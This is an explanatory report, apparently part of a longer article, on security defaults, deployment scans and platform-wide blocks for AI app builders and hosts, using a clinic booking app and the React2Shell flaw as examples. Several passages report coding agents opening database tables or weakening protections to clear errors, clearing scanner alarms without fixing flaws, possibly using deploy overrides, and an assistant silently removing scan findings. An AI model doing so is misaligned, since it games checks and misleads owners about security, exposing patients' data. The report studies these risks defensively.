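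Owners can also undo the new default by running a short set of commands, which Supabase publishes for anyone whose application stops working. Professional developers need that option, but it also lets an owner, or an agent with the owner's access, restore the old default.

The outcome for the clinic depends a good deal on Lovable. Supabase advises companies that create databases for customers to put the grant, row-level security and the access rules in the same piece of code. If Lovable's code does this properly, the clinic gets a safe table that works. If it adds the grant but omits the rules, Supabase's safer default has no effect on the clinic. Supabase sent its notices to the owners and administrators of each project, so the manager, who has no Supabase account, presumably never received one.

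### Whether an agent will simply open the table again

One objection is that an agent told to make the invoice page work will add the missing grant. If Amira's page requests a table that has no grant, the database returns "permission denied" and a hint containing the command that would add it. Supabase says it intends this, so that an agent can correct itself instead of leaving behind a page that doesn't work.

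Suppose the clinic's agent creates the invoice table without enabling row-level security. The page fails, the agent runs the suggested command, and the manager sees a working page. If the failed request came from a visitor who had not logged in, the command opens the table to everyone, and the stranger can again read all three invoices. If it came from Amira while she was logged in, the command opens the table only to people with accounts, so the stranger has to register first.

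The objection is therefore correct about the tables that an application's pages use, which will often include the most sensitive ones. But the new default has three effects that an obliging agent does not undo.

Under the new default, tables that no page uses stay closed. An agent may make a backup copy of the patient list before changing it, or a table of error logs that happens to contain phone numbers. The old default made such tables open as soon as they were created. Keeping them closed causes no errors, so the agent has no reason to open them.

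The command in the hint also grants only the missing permission. If the page needs to read invoices, the agent grants read access, so the stranger cannot change Ben's bill. The old default granted permission to read, add, change and delete all at once.

Finally, each grant leaves a line in the project's code. Nobody at the clinic will read it, but Lovable or Supabase can search for tables that have a grant for anonymous visitors and no row-level security. Before the change, that search would have returned many tables whose grants nobody had requested, whereas a grant on a new table now at least shows that a person or program requested it.

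None of this shows how often agents configure access correctly. Supabase publishes instructions that agents can load, which tell them to set up the grant, row-level security and the rules together. An agent that follows them produces the second row of the example, with the own-rows rule. Someone could test this in a small experiment by giving several agents the same fifty requests under the old and new defaults and counting the tables that a stranger can read afterwards.

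There is some evidence that nobody would stop an agent that got it wrong. UpGuard (2026) analysed more than 18,000 coding-agent settings files that were public on GitHub and found that one in five developers let their agents take high-risk actions without human oversight. These developers use coding tools directly, and customers of app builders probably supervise less. Deng and colleagues also traced flaws to agents that weakened a protection to clear an error, which supports the same conclusion.

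A stronger default would give every new table no grant and switch on row-level security, however the table was created. An agent that ran the suggested command would then get an empty list, because a table with row-level security and no rules returns no rows. It would have to write a rule to fill Amira's page. The shortest rule that works is still "true", but the agent would at least be working on who should see each invoice. Supabase could also change the hint to suggest a rule that limits users to their own rows, along with the grant.

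Supabase can't supply a correct default access rule for every table, because the rule depends on choices specific to each application, such as whether receptionists should see all invoices or whether patients may see each other's reviews. A wrong rule can be worse than a missing one. The entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 flaws in an application for setting exams and managing grades that Lovable had featured on its Discover page. The application's access check was reversed, so it blocked real users and admitted strangers. Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable* reports that the flaws exposed the data of more than 18,000 people. A setting that required access control would have made no difference, because the application already had it.

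### Pages that are public by default

Database rules don't protect an application that shows its data to whoever opens the page. If the clinic's staff dashboard has no login and displays the day's appointments, a stranger needs only the web address to see them. Many of the applications Red Access found were like this, and search engines had indexed a good number of them.

The app builder or host sets the default for who can open a newly published application. Some of the tools that Red Access examined made applications public unless the user changed the setting. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, told Axios that users choose whether an application is public and can change this with one click. A Base44 spokesperson said the owners of two of the applications in question had deliberately made them public, and complained that Red Access had withheld the addresses needed to check the rest.

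Both companies have a point, since an outsider can't always tell whether a setting was a mistake or a decision. But making a setting easy to change does little to help someone who doesn't know it exists. Dor Zvi, the head of Red Access, doubts that training will solve this: "I don't think it's feasible to educate the whole world around security."

It is harder to choose a single default for all applications in hosting than in databases, because most people who publish a website want others to see it. An app builder can choose access settings better than a general-purpose host because it has the user's request. The clinic manager wrote that staff should see the day's appointments, which is enough for the agent to put that page behind a login and leave the booking form open. When the request doesn't make clear who should be able to open a page, the app builder can ask the user, who can answer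 without knowing anything about databases.

### Evidence that defaults work

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the effect of Supabase's change. The two large scans of autumn 2026 cannot be used to measure it, because both collected their data before the change reached existing projects and neither published separate results for databases created before and after 30 May.

Supabase is in a good position to find out because it introduced the new default gradually, so for a few weeks some new projects had it and others did not. A few months later, the company could count the tables in each group that a stranger can read, excluding those that look intentionally public. It would also need to count how many owners restored the old setting. If most of the difference between the groups disappeared within weeks, that would support the objection that agents just open the tables again.

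In 2021 Google began turning on two-step verification, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, for people who had not requested it. In February 2022 it reported that it had enrolled more than 150 million people and that the number of compromised accounts among them had fallen by half. Google chose accounts that already had suitable backup details and published no comparison with similar accounts left alone, so the change may not have caused the whole drop. Still, a drop of that size is good evidence that a default can protect people who would never look for the setting.

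The comparison with Google makes Supabase's change look better than it is, because Google applied its new setting to existing accounts, where the risk already was, while Supabase left existing tables open. Amazon made the same choice as Supabase in 2023, when it began blocking public access to new storage areas on its cloud service but left existing ones unchanged. Such changes reduce the number of new mistakes, but the total falls only as old applications close or someone repairs them.

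The two defaults also differ in how much pressure there is to undo them. A Google user who accepts two-step verification logs in slightly more slowly but still has a working account, so there is little reason to turn it off. A closed table stops the invoice page from working until somebody grants access, and in an agent-built application the agent usually does this. Supabase's change is therefore likely to help most with forgotten tables. For tables the application uses, such as invoices and patient lists, its value depends on the access rules the agent then writes.

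## Checks before an application goes live

If the clinic's agent writes a wrong access rule, the platform has a chance to catch it before any patient uses the page. Publishing takes seconds to minutes, and during that time the platform can examine the code and often the database settings. Refusing to publish does little damage, because a new application has no users yet and an existing one can keep running its previous version.

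### What a platform can inspect

The simplest check searches for leaked passwords and keys. Netlify's *Secrets Controller* says that when a customer marks a value as secret, the company searches the code and the finished files for it. This finds only marked secrets. Netlify's newer "smart detection" instead searches for text in the format of a key or database login, so it would miss a password like "physio2026". Secrets can also remain in old versions of the code. GitLab, a code-storage service, scans only the current version by default, so it misses a key that an agent deleted last week, even though anyone with access to the repository can still find it.

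The platform compares the application's packages with public lists of known flaws to find vulnerable components. This check can't find unreported flaws, and a match doesn't prove that the application uses the faulty part of the package. Lovable therefore reports only critical flaws, and excludes any that it knows can't affect its applications or that attackers seem unlikely to exploit. Replit repeats the check when someone discloses a new flaw. Replit's *Security* also describes a separate filter that stops known malicious packages from being installed.

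A platform that runs the database can read the access settings directly. Lovable's check flags rules that admit everyone and tables without row-level security. Base44 also flags private fields, such as phone numbers, in tables that are public on purpose. These checks miss most rules that restrict access but admit the wrong people.

Static analysis reads the code without running it and compares it with a list of dangerous patterns, such as a database command built from whatever a visitor typed. It misses mistakes that have no recognisable pattern and raises false alarms when a listed pattern is harmless in context.

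The platform can also start a copy of the application and attack it. Replit's *Black-box pen tests* describes a test that uses a browser and network requests but not the source code. Aikido, a security company, offers similar tests to Lovable's customers. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but an application can pass the test and still have flaws, because the tester may not have found the right page or had the right kind of account.

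### What app builders and hosts run

| | At publication | When the user asks | Effect of a serious finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lovable** | Checks of access rules, packages and tools open to AI assistants | AI review of all the code | A warning, unless the workspace has turned on blocking |
| **Replit** | A security scan | AI review of all the code; test attack | A block or a listed finding, depending on a setting |
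| **Base44** | A display of the last scan's status | The scan itself | A warning |
| **Netlify** | Search for secrets | | A failed build, unless the customer has switched the search off |
| **Vercel's v0** | Checks for exposed secrets and other flaws | | A blocked deployment |

Lovable (2026) introduced its current publication scan on 1 June and said it takes 10 to 15 seconds. It called this the basic scan and the fuller review the deep scan, but its documentation now calls them automatic and advanced checks. Only the advanced checks look for flaws in the application's own code, where Deng and colleagues found most access flaws. These checks are free, but the clinic's manager has to start them. They usually take 3 to 13 minutes, according to Lovable's *Security view*.

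If the automatic checks find a critical problem in the clinic's database, Lovable shows it to the manager when she clicks Publish. She can send the problem to the agent to fix, or she can publish anyway. A workspace's owner can turn off the option to publish anyway, but it is off by default only in new Enterprise workspaces. At the clinic, the manager would have to find the setting and restrict herself. According to KIberblick, Crissy Field found exposures in pages archived up to September, so the new scan had not solved the problem by then.

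Replit has a similar setting, and its *Project Security Center* says that enterprises can require the block for every application. Even then, a user can publish by dismissing the finding. Base44's *Running a security scan* says that the platform's warning "doesn't stop you from publishing".

Platforms are stricter about exposed secrets. Netlify's *Smart Secret Scanning for AI-Generated Code* reports that smart detection blocked deployments from 17% of the applications it scanned during its launch week in June 2025. The feature is on by default, but only for paying customers. Vercel's *When code is written by AI, secure defaults must be the foundation* reports that v0 blocked more than 17,000 deployments over exposed secrets in 30 days that summer.

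Vercel overstates its results by counting every insecure deployment it blocked as a prevented security incident. The keys it caught most often included ones for Google Maps and reCAPTCHA, and both services issue some keys that are meant to appear in web pages. Other blocks did prevent harm, by stopping more than a thousand people from exposing their Supabase back-end and database keys. Neither company's figure separates false alarms from blocks that prevented harm.

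Customers can override Netlify's block. In a forum post titled *Can't build due to secret scanning*, a customer describes builds that failed because of what the customer considered false positives. The customer could have listed those values as exceptions but turned off the scan instead. An agent with access to the project's settings could do the same. Vercel's *New deployments of vulnerable Next.js applications are now blocked by default* describes another block that can be turned off, which the next section covers.

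### How accurate the scanners are

Scanners that look for patterns in code perform poorly on AI-written code. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, had reviewers check 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o for the weakness each task was designed to provoke, then compared the results with those of two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran the scanners Semgrep and Bandit on code written for three sets of programming tasks. The table uses their results for working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of their three models. The false alarm rates are calculated from the detection rates and other figures in the two papers.

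| Scanner and programs | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, GPT-4o programs | 34% | about 11% |
| Semgrep, GPT-4o programs | 54% | about 31% |
| CodeQL and Semgrep agreeing, GPT-4o programs | 30% | about 6% |
| Semgrep or Bandit, SecEvalPlus tasks | 4% | about 2% |
| Semgrep or Bandit, BaxBench tasks | 32% | about 36% |
| Semgrep or Bandit, RiskyPy tasks | 94% | about 86% |

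The results vary so much because the tasks lead to different mistakes. Many weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no pattern for a scanner to match. RiskyPy includes only tasks on which a scanner had flagged a model's solution, so a high detection rate was almost guaranteed. On BaxBench, the most common alarm concerned a network setting that the task required. None of the three sets represents what people publish through app builders, but they show that a scanner can catch most insecure programs in one set and miss nearly all of those in another.

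A clean scan is therefore weak evidence of safety. In *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026), Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo had one AI agent look for flaws in 654 programs that Bandit and Semgrep had passed, then had another try to exploit them. The attacks worked at least partly on 95 programs, or 14.5%. The programs came from collections of security-sensitive and deliberately vulnerable code, so the rate for ordinary applications may be lower. *SecDrift* (2026) checked by hand categories of weakness in which scanners had flagged nothing. For two of them, malicious scripts in web pages and weak cryptography, the clean results were mostly due to gaps in what the scanners could detect. Results also vary between scanners. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), CodeQL reported 37 kinds of weakness in a body of AI-written code, while Snyk Code reported 10.

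People also disagree about whether a program is secure. Two software engineers who independently judged 50 of the RiskyPy programs for Lunghi and colleagues agreed on only 33. Some of the errors counted in these studies may therefore come from incorrect reference labels.

### What a 2% false alarm rate means

Suppose a platform handles 100,000 deployments a day, about the number of new applications Aikido gives for Lovable. If 10,000 of those deployments have a serious flaw and the scanner wrongly flags 2% of the other 90,000, it raises 1,800 false alarms a day. If none had a serious flaw, it would raise 2,000 false alarms.

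If a person needed ten minutes to check each of the 1,800 false alarms, the work would take 300 hours a day, or about 38 full-time staff. The staff would also have to check the correct alarms, because they can't tell the two apart in advance. If the scanner found 34% of the flawed applications, it would raise 3,400 correct alarms, and about two in three alarms would be correct. If it found only 4%, it would raise 400 correct alarms, and more than four in five alarms would be false.

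No scanner in the table combined a 34% detection rate with a false-alarm rate as low as 2%. At CodeQL's measured false-alarm rate of 11%, the platform would have 9,900 false alarms a day. Blocking every application that raised an alarm would stop thousands of sound ones daily, which helps explain why app builders mostly warn rather than block.

Sending the findings to the agent saves staff time. Lovable has a button for fixing all of them at once, and Vercel lets an agent run security checks on a project's settings, apply fixes and check again. But an agent can clear a scanner's alarms without making the application safer. Lunghi and colleagues used RiskyPy to compare programs written with and without scanner feedback. The feedback significantly increased the share of working programs with no alarms in all 12 comparisons, but it significantly increased the share of working and secure programs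 in only two.

False alarms can also lead an agent to break the application. On BaxBench, the models removed a required network setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions put the task ahead of the scanner's advice. The models that app builders use may handle such conflicts better.

Vercel (2026) gives more weight to missed flaws than to false alarms in DeepSecBench, its test of AI reviewers, because false alarms "don't make code less secure". That is reasonable when a security engineer reads the results, but less so when the reader is the clinic's manager, who may respond to a false alarm by switching off the scan or letting the agent break a working page.

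### Why a wrong rule is harder to find than a missing one

A simple search of the database settings will find a missing rule, but it may not find a wrong one. Suppose the clinic's agent has written a rule for the appointments table that lets logged-in users read any appointment at their own clinic. This works for the staff, but patients also have accounts, so Amira can read Ben's appointments and the reasons for his visits. Row-level security is on, and the rule keeps out strangers. The same rule would be correct in an application that only staff could log in to. To find the mistake, the checker has to know that patients should see only their own appointments, and that information isn't in the rule.

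A few kinds of access rule are wrong in almost any application. If the clinic's database decides who is staff from a "role" field in each user's profile, and users can edit their own profiles, a patient can change "patient" to "staff". Base44's scan lists the user-editable fields that access rules rely on, and it can do so without knowing what the application is for. However, each check of this kind covers only one type of mistake.

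An AI reviewer can check more because it can work out what the application is for. The manager originally asked for staff to see the day's appointments and didn't mention patients seeing each other's. A reviewer with that request and the code could notice that the rule is too broad. It could also create two patient accounts in a test copy and try to read one patient's appointments from the other's account.

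The best evidence on real flaws comes from Airbnb. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested whether AI agents could find flaws that outside researchers, hired testers and the company's engineers had already found in its software. Authorisation errors, which let people see or do things they shouldn't, were especially common in the company's records. The agents reviewed the code without knowing what the flaws were. The best model found 57% of 40 flaws when it reviewed the code change that introduced each one. In a separate test, the best model found 69% of 49 flaws when it searched the code from just before the repair.

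The reviewer did far better than a scanner that can't detect authorisation errors at all, though the samples are small. The 57% may be somewhat high, because the researchers had tuned the reviewer's instructions and saw signs that such tuning fitted their particular cases too closely. Newer models may do better. The rates also don't show how many false alarms such a reviewer would give an app builder.

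### Whether an AI reviewer shares the author's blind spots

If the same model writes and reviews the clinic's access rule, it might make the same wrong assumption twice. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can replace human reviewers, acknowledges this risk and recommends several reviewers, possibly based on different models.

A model may miss a flaw while writing code but recognise it on review. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical prover to confirm flaws in AI-written programs, then asked each model to review its own. The models recognised 70 of 89 as vulnerable, whereas CodeQL had found none of the 90 in the full set. Every program in the test was vulnerable, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored perfectly, but the result still suggests that models can often recognise mistakes they have just made. However, *SecReason* (2026) gives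 an example in which a model reviewed its own code and missed the omission that made it unsafe.

Having a second model review the work helps somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors, not only security flaws, in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude rather than from its being a different model.

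App builders therefore probably gain more from running an AI review at all than from choosing a different model for it. Lovable could start its advanced checks automatically the first time an application that holds personal data goes public. A 13-minute delay would matter little to a clinic that has gone years without online booking, for example. But running a full review on every deployment would be expensive. At the 14 million tokens per application that Deng and colleagues used, reviewing 100,000 deployments a day would take 1.4 trillion tokens daily.

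The app builder also has to decide who can dismiss a finding. When a Base44 user asks for a fix to a code flaw, the AI chat first checks whether anyone could exploit it. If it concludes that nobody could, it removes the finding, and the user can't restore it from the Security page. This spares people false alarms they can't judge, but it also lets the assistant that helps build the application overrule the scanner. If the assistant is wrong, the manager sees a report that omits a real flaw.

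### Stricter checks inside companies

A company can impose rules that its employees and their agents cannot switch off. Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI Vibe Coding Platform* describes how to build an internal app builder with such rules. The design treats all AI-generated code as untrusted and relies mainly on limiting what the code can do, which makes sense given how much scanners miss. The guide is about Cloudflare's own products and reports no results.

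Suppose an employee in a finance department wants a tool that matches invoices with payments. She logs in with her company account and describes the tool. Her prompts pass through a gateway that logs them and can block confidential data before it reaches the model's supplier. The code the agent writes runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't touch the company's live systems. If the tool needs to fetch payments from another service, Cloudflare's platform adds the password to the request on the way out, so the code never holds the password and can't leak it.

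The tool then enters a deployment pipeline, which runs security checks and scans the tool's packages. A person also reviews the tool if the company requires it. The company can write its requirements as policy rules that the pipeline applies, such as "refuse any application that reads payment records unless the security team has approved it". The employee can't override a refusal, because someone else makes that decision.

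Signed build records can prevent the agent from changing the tool after approval. The build service records which source code it used, how it built the tool and a digital fingerprint of the finished files. It signs the record with a key that neither the employee nor her agent holds. The production servers accept only files that match a signed record of an approved version. If the agent changes a single line, the fingerprint no longer matches and the servers reject the new version. The open standard SLSA sets out what such records should contain. A signature proves where the files came from, but a tool with a valid signature can still have a wrong access rule.

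Once the tool is live, employees must log in to open it, and it can reach only the databases and services the company has attached to it. An access rule that is too broad could still let one employee see another's invoices, but strangers on the internet couldn't get in.

Cloudflare's design also includes a central catalogue that records each application's owner, team, data sources and use. Lovable's *Security center* similarly lists each project's publication status and security findings. These lists cover only applications built on the approved platform. Zeltser argues in *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding* that approval gates fail when employees build elsewhere, and that companies can't expect people to register their own tools. He recommends finding these tools automatically through network monitoring and software on employees' computers, then reserving the closest oversight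 for those that handle sensitive data. He also recommends that the catalogue flag an application when its builder leaves, so that someone else can take it over or shut it down.

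## Blocking one known vulnerability across a whole platform

The clinic's faulty access rule is hard to find because it exists in one application and nobody has reported it. A flaw is easier for a platform to find when a researcher has already identified it in a component that thousands of applications share. The platform can search every application for that component without working out what each one is for.

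React2Shell, a flaw that became public on 3 December 2025, is the clearest test so far of blocking a known vulnerability across a whole platform. Hosting platforms used almost every control they had against it, and several published accounts of what happened.

### A request that runs the attacker's code

React is a popular library for building web pages, and Vercel maintains Next.js, a framework built on it. React Server Components let a page do part of its work on the server. The server converts data from browsers into a form the program can use, but React didn't check that data properly. An attacker could therefore run their own code on the server with a single request and without logging in, according to Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief*. The flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10.

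If the clinic's tool had run on a vulnerable server, an attacker could have copied any secret key stored there. With a secret Supabase key, the attacker could have read every patient's record even if the row-level rules were correct.

The flaw was in Next.js versions 15.0.0 to 16.0.6, according to Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025). Sylvie, a researcher who helped find the flaw, writes on sylvie.fyi that a scan of 4 million web domains found about 2% using Next.js. Some of those sites ran versions too old to have the flaw.

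### Four days' notice

According to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025), Lachlan Davidson, who found the flaw with Sylvie, reported it on 29 November to Meta, the company that created React. Vercel and other companies then had four days to prepare before the React team announced the flaw and released its fix together. They needed the time because attackers can compare the old code with the fixed code to work out what was wrong. A working attack was public about 30 hours after the announcement.

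During those four days Vercel helped design firewall rules to recognise the attack, and hosts installed them without explaining why. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports that Talha Tariq, Vercel's chief technology officer, relied on personal relationships with security leaders at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere. He thinks the industry needs a more sustainable arrangement. The plan also depended on the discretion of two friends, who signed a paper agreement not to reveal the flaw to anyone else without each other's consent.

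### Firewall rules for every customer

A web application firewall can protect an application even if its owner does nothing. Cloudflare (2025) turned on its new rules for all customers whose traffic passed through its firewall, including those on free plans. Microsoft instead published rules that Azure customers had to add themselves, which is of little use to owners who don't know what React is.

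The best evidence that the rules worked comes from people who tried to get past them. On the day of the announcement, Sylvie and Davidson tested their attack on companies that pay researchers for reporting flaws. It worked on a few sites, but Cloudflare and other firewall providers blocked it on many more. Although the two knew the flaw better than anyone, they spent about ten hours on one approach without much success. They got past Cloudflare's firewall another way that night and reported the method to the company.

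Firewalls have this weakness because they filter requests by appearance. An attacker can often write the same instruction in a form the firewall doesn't recognise but the server still acts on. Each new rule blocks one such form, or several similar ones. Publishing the rules can also help attackers. According to Sylvie, people who worked alongside the author of the first public attack said Amazon's published rules had given them a big clue.

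On 5 December Vercel began offering up to $50,000 for each new way to bypass its firewall. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports that 116 researchers took part, that the company paid them over $1 million, and that it updated the firewall 20 times in 48 hours. CyberScoop counts 20 distinct bypasses, while Sylvie, who shared five of the rewards with Davidson, counts 23. Two days after the announcement, then, rules that experts had prepared in advance could still be bypassed in at least 20 ways. Vercel fixed these quickly, but few hosts could spend a million dollars on finding them.

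Vercel also reports blocking more than 6 million attempts against applications that ran vulnerable versions, 2.3 million of them in one 24-hour period. The number of break-ins prevented is smaller, because attackers send many requests to the same site and some would have failed anyway. Cloudflare's figure of 582 million matches in under nine days is an even looser measure of break-ins prevented, because it includes requests to sites that were never vulnerable. Four of the ten most common programs sending the requests also identified themselves as security teams' scanners.

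A firewall alone did not protect some applications on Railway, a smaller hosting platform. Railway installed the recommended firewall rules on 3 December and kept refining them. In its first notice to customers, *Security Alert*, it wrote, "Your service is protected while behind our infrastructure." On 16 December, attackers used requests that Railway had not seen before to break into customers' applications and install a cryptominer, which uses other people's computers to earn cryptocurrency.

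According to *Incident Report* (Dunnagan and Chen, 2025), the miners used so much computing power that they slowed other customers' applications on the same machines. This affected less than 10% of everything running on Railway, and engineers needed just over four hours to restore normal service. Railway found no evidence that the attackers had taken passwords or keys, but advised the affected customers to replace them.

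Emergency rules carry a risk of their own, and one of Cloudflare's changes during the response caused an outage, which a later section covers.

### Refusing vulnerable versions

A host can also refuse to publish any application that contains a vulnerable version. Checking the version is more reliable than recognising attacks, because an attacker can rewrite a request but can't change which version of Next.js the application uses. It is also more reliable than testing the application with an attack. Soon after the announcement, someone published a fake exploit, and some scanners built on it wrongly reported vulnerable sites as safe.

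Google's Firebase hosting service added a version check on the day of the announcement. The public record of the change, annajowang (2025), *Block vulnerable nextjs versions*, shows that the rush let an error through. Within hours, a colleague reported that the change seemed to have broken his builds, because the check relied on a missing package. Google's AI reviewer had missed this problem but flagged the vulnerability's official catalogue numbers as placeholders because they seemed to refer to a future year.

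Vercel introduced a similar block, and Netlify (2025) announced one on 8 December. Railway had none until after the attack on 16 December. An earlier block would have stopped customers from publishing vulnerable applications in the meantime, but it would not have removed those already running. This is the main limit of version blocking, because an application that nobody has updated since November stays online with the flaw.

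Version blocking suits agent-built software better than this limit suggests, because agents often start new projects with old components. When Sylvie asked Claude for a small Next.js application in December 2025, it chose version 14.2.15, which was too old to have the flaw. But jpryor reports in *v0 building on vulnerable version of Next.js* that v0, Vercel's own app builder, produced a website on the vulnerable version 15.2.4, and that Vercel then refused to publish it. A reply mentions the May 2026 security release, so this happened months after the fix for React2Shell became available. Without the block, the new website would have gone online with a widely known flaw.

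### Warnings and automatic upgrades

To repair applications that were already running, Vercel first had to reach their owners, so it put a banner in the dashboard of every customer whose live application used a vulnerable version. On 5 December it released a small program that upgrades a project, and on 8 December it announced that its AI agent could find vulnerable projects and propose the upgrade as a pull request.

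Each of these measures still needs someone to act. Someone has to merge the pull request, and an owner who rarely opens the dashboard may not see the banner in time. Speed mattered because attacks on Netlify peaked on 8 December, five days after the announcement. Railway emailed the owners of applications it knew were vulnerable, but it couldn't tell which versions some customers used because they had packaged their applications in a way its tools didn't read.

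Vercel had more control over applications built with v0. It began to repair existing v0 projects automatically over several days and gave users a button to have v0 repair their projects sooner. If the clinic's manager had used v0, she could have pressed that button without knowing what React is. Automatic repair is probably best for owners like her, though an upgrade can break a working page and she would have to notice if it did.

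Upgrading the live application doesn't remove its old versions, which Vercel keeps online at their own addresses. An attacker may still be able to reach the vulnerable code there, so Vercel advised customers to put those addresses behind a login. Upgrading also doesn't stop an attacker from using keys that were already stolen, so Vercel told owners to replace all their secrets if their application had been online and unpatched at 1 p.m. Pacific time on 4 December.

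Sometimes the repair is faulty. On 11 December the React and Next.js teams disclosed two related flaws, one that could freeze a server and one that could reveal its source code. The first repairs were incomplete, and according to Netlify's *Action required* (2025), anyone who had upgraded during a window of about three and a half hours had to upgrade again.

### Changing the runtime

The runtime is the program that executes an application's code. The hosting platform usually owns it and can change it without editing the application. The React2Shell attack made the server turn part of a request into new code and run it. Cloudflare's service for running applications, Workers, doesn't let programs create code in this way, so the attack failed there whatever the request looked like.

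Vercel added a comparable protection during the response and disclosed it on 19 December. Malte Ubl of Vercel says it stops the attack from running code while React is preparing a page. A Vercel engineer who posts as jrsyo describes moving "a vast number of old deployments" to the changed runtime. This protected applications whose owners had ignored every warning, including the old versions that Vercel keeps online.

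The change also let Vercel count the firewall's failures, because any attack that reached the new protection had already got past the firewall. Vercel concluded that the firewall had been "extraordinarily effective". That count can't cover the first days. On 4 December, Sylvie got past the firewall on a Vercel-hosted site and found nothing behind it to stop the attack. Sylvie also writes that Vercel's chief executive claimed several times that the firewall was fully protecting vulnerable sites. Such claims are harmful even when nearly true, because an owner who believes them has no reason to upgrade.

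Runtime changes also have limits. Vercel's protection removes one way of running an attacker's code, so it presumably would not have stopped attacks using the two flaws of 11 December, which could be exploited without running any. A platform's existing safeguards can help with such flaws. Netlify, for example, cuts off a frozen request after 30 to 40 seconds, which reduced the damage from the first flaw.

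### The setting that switches the block off

Customers can override Vercel's version block and publish the vulnerable version by adding a project setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY". Railway initially allowed no override but reversed that decision after customers complained.

Many of the complaints were about false alarms. Railway's check searched the whole project for any mention of a vulnerable version. It blocked one customer because of an old file in an unused folder, and others because a package they used listed the Next.js versions it could work with. Railway's own website failed the check for a similar reason. One customer told the company, "It's not your responsibility to keep my application safe." A Railway employee answered that the company had to think of all its users, including "some non-technical folks, vibe coders, etc."

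In *Blocking deploy of security vulnerabilities is not acceptable*, the customer anukari made a better argument against the block. Suppose attackers are exploiting a worse flaw in the application's own code and the owner has a fix ready. If the live version already contains the vulnerable package, deploying the fix adds no risk, but blocking it leaves the worse flaw open. Anukari suggested that the platform warn owners first and block deploys only after a deadline.

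Railway replied that an infected application can harm others on the same machines, as the cryptominers had just done. This risk is a good reason to block React2Shell but a weak one in anukari's case, because the flaws that triggered the block could only make the customer's own site hang. A platform could keep its fixed blocks for flaws that let attackers run code, and let owners publish urgent repairs when the new version is no more vulnerable than the live one.

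Railway added an override that turns off its whole check for vulnerable packages, whereas Vercel's override applies to a single flaw. When Vercel later blocked vulnerable versions of another package, next-mdx-remote, it created a separate setting, so a customer who had overridden the first block still got the second. Later blocks would not protect a Railway customer who used the override to get past a false alarm in December and then forgot about it. In 2026, heloy702 reported another false alarm in *False positive security scan blocking deployment*, and a fellow user posted the override as the solution.

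An agent told to "make it deploy" might do the same. Railway's tools let coding agents publish applications and manage their settings for a user, and Vercel's public notice of the block includes the exact override. Deng and colleagues found that agents sometimes clear an error by weakening a protection. However, there seems to be no documented case of an agent using either override. In jpryor's report, v0 chose the vulnerable version, but there is no sign that it tried to override the block.

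The safe way past the React2Shell refusal was also easy, since an agent usually had to change only one version number. The error that jpryor received included the instruction to "update immediately". Supabase's error for a closed table instead includes a suggestion to run the command that opens the table. The override becomes more tempting when upgrading doesn't clear the error, as happened to several of Railway's customers. An agent might also dismiss a genuine refusal if, like Google's reviewer, it mistakes a recent flaw for an invented one.

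Hosts can influence what an agent does next. Vercel's command-line tool detects when an agent is using it and suggests other commands if one can't finish, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-44479* (2026). The entry reports that these suggestions could repeat the user's access token in plain text. After a refusal, the tool could suggest the upgrade and leave out the override. Vercel already counts the deployments that agents start, so it could also settle the question of how agents behave by checking how many of those projects have the override.

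### Later flaws that firewalls could not stop

In May 2026 the React and Next.js teams disclosed another twelve flaws, and a thirteenth notice followed a day later because one repair was incomplete. This time Vercel added no firewall rules, saying that the flaws "cannot be reliably blocked" there. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* assessed the first twelve one by one:

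| Cloudflare's first assessment | Flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rules give cover | 1 | Requests that overload the server |
| Still looking for a safe rule | 2 | Getting past a login check through the page-preloading feature |
| A customer could write a rule for one site, but a rule for everyone might break applications | 5 | Overloading the service that resizes images |
| No safe rule for everyone | 4 | Making the server contact other systems on the attacker's behalf |

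Several of the flaws let a visitor bypass middleware, code that can check whether someone has logged in before the server sends a page. Such a request can look much like an ordinary one, so a firewall strict enough to stop it might also block real users. If the clinic's staff dashboard relied on middleware alone, a stranger could have opened it. An experienced developer might write a narrow firewall rule for that one page, but the clinic's manager could not.

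On 7 May Cloudflare released an emergency rule for the page-preloading flaw, although Vercel had judged that no rule would be reliable. Cloudflare complained of "minimal advance notice", so some of the gaps in the first assessment may be due to a lack of time. Next.js has since moved to scheduled security releases, starting in July 2026. Next.js (2026) mentions firewall rules as a way to protect applications whose owners haven't yet upgraded them.

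Platforms protected customers better where they ran the affected component themselves. Four kinds of flaw in the May release, including the one in image resizing, did not affect projects on Netlify. In August 2026 the Next.js team disclosed two critical flaws that could let strangers run code on a server. One involved AVIF images, so Vercel (2026) stopped its image service from processing them and sent them to visitors unchanged. Pages might load a little more slowly, but customers did not have to act. The other flaw affected only Windows servers, and Vercel uses Linux. Owners who ran Next.js on their own servers had to upgrade.

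### When a platform-wide block works

Firewall rules and version blocks work only against known flaws. React2Shell had been in Next.js since version 15.0.0, but no platform could write a rule for it before Davidson's report. Limits on the runtime can also stop attacks that use unknown flaws. Cloudflare Workers resisted the attack before anyone at Cloudflare knew of it, because the service already denied every program the ability the attack needed.

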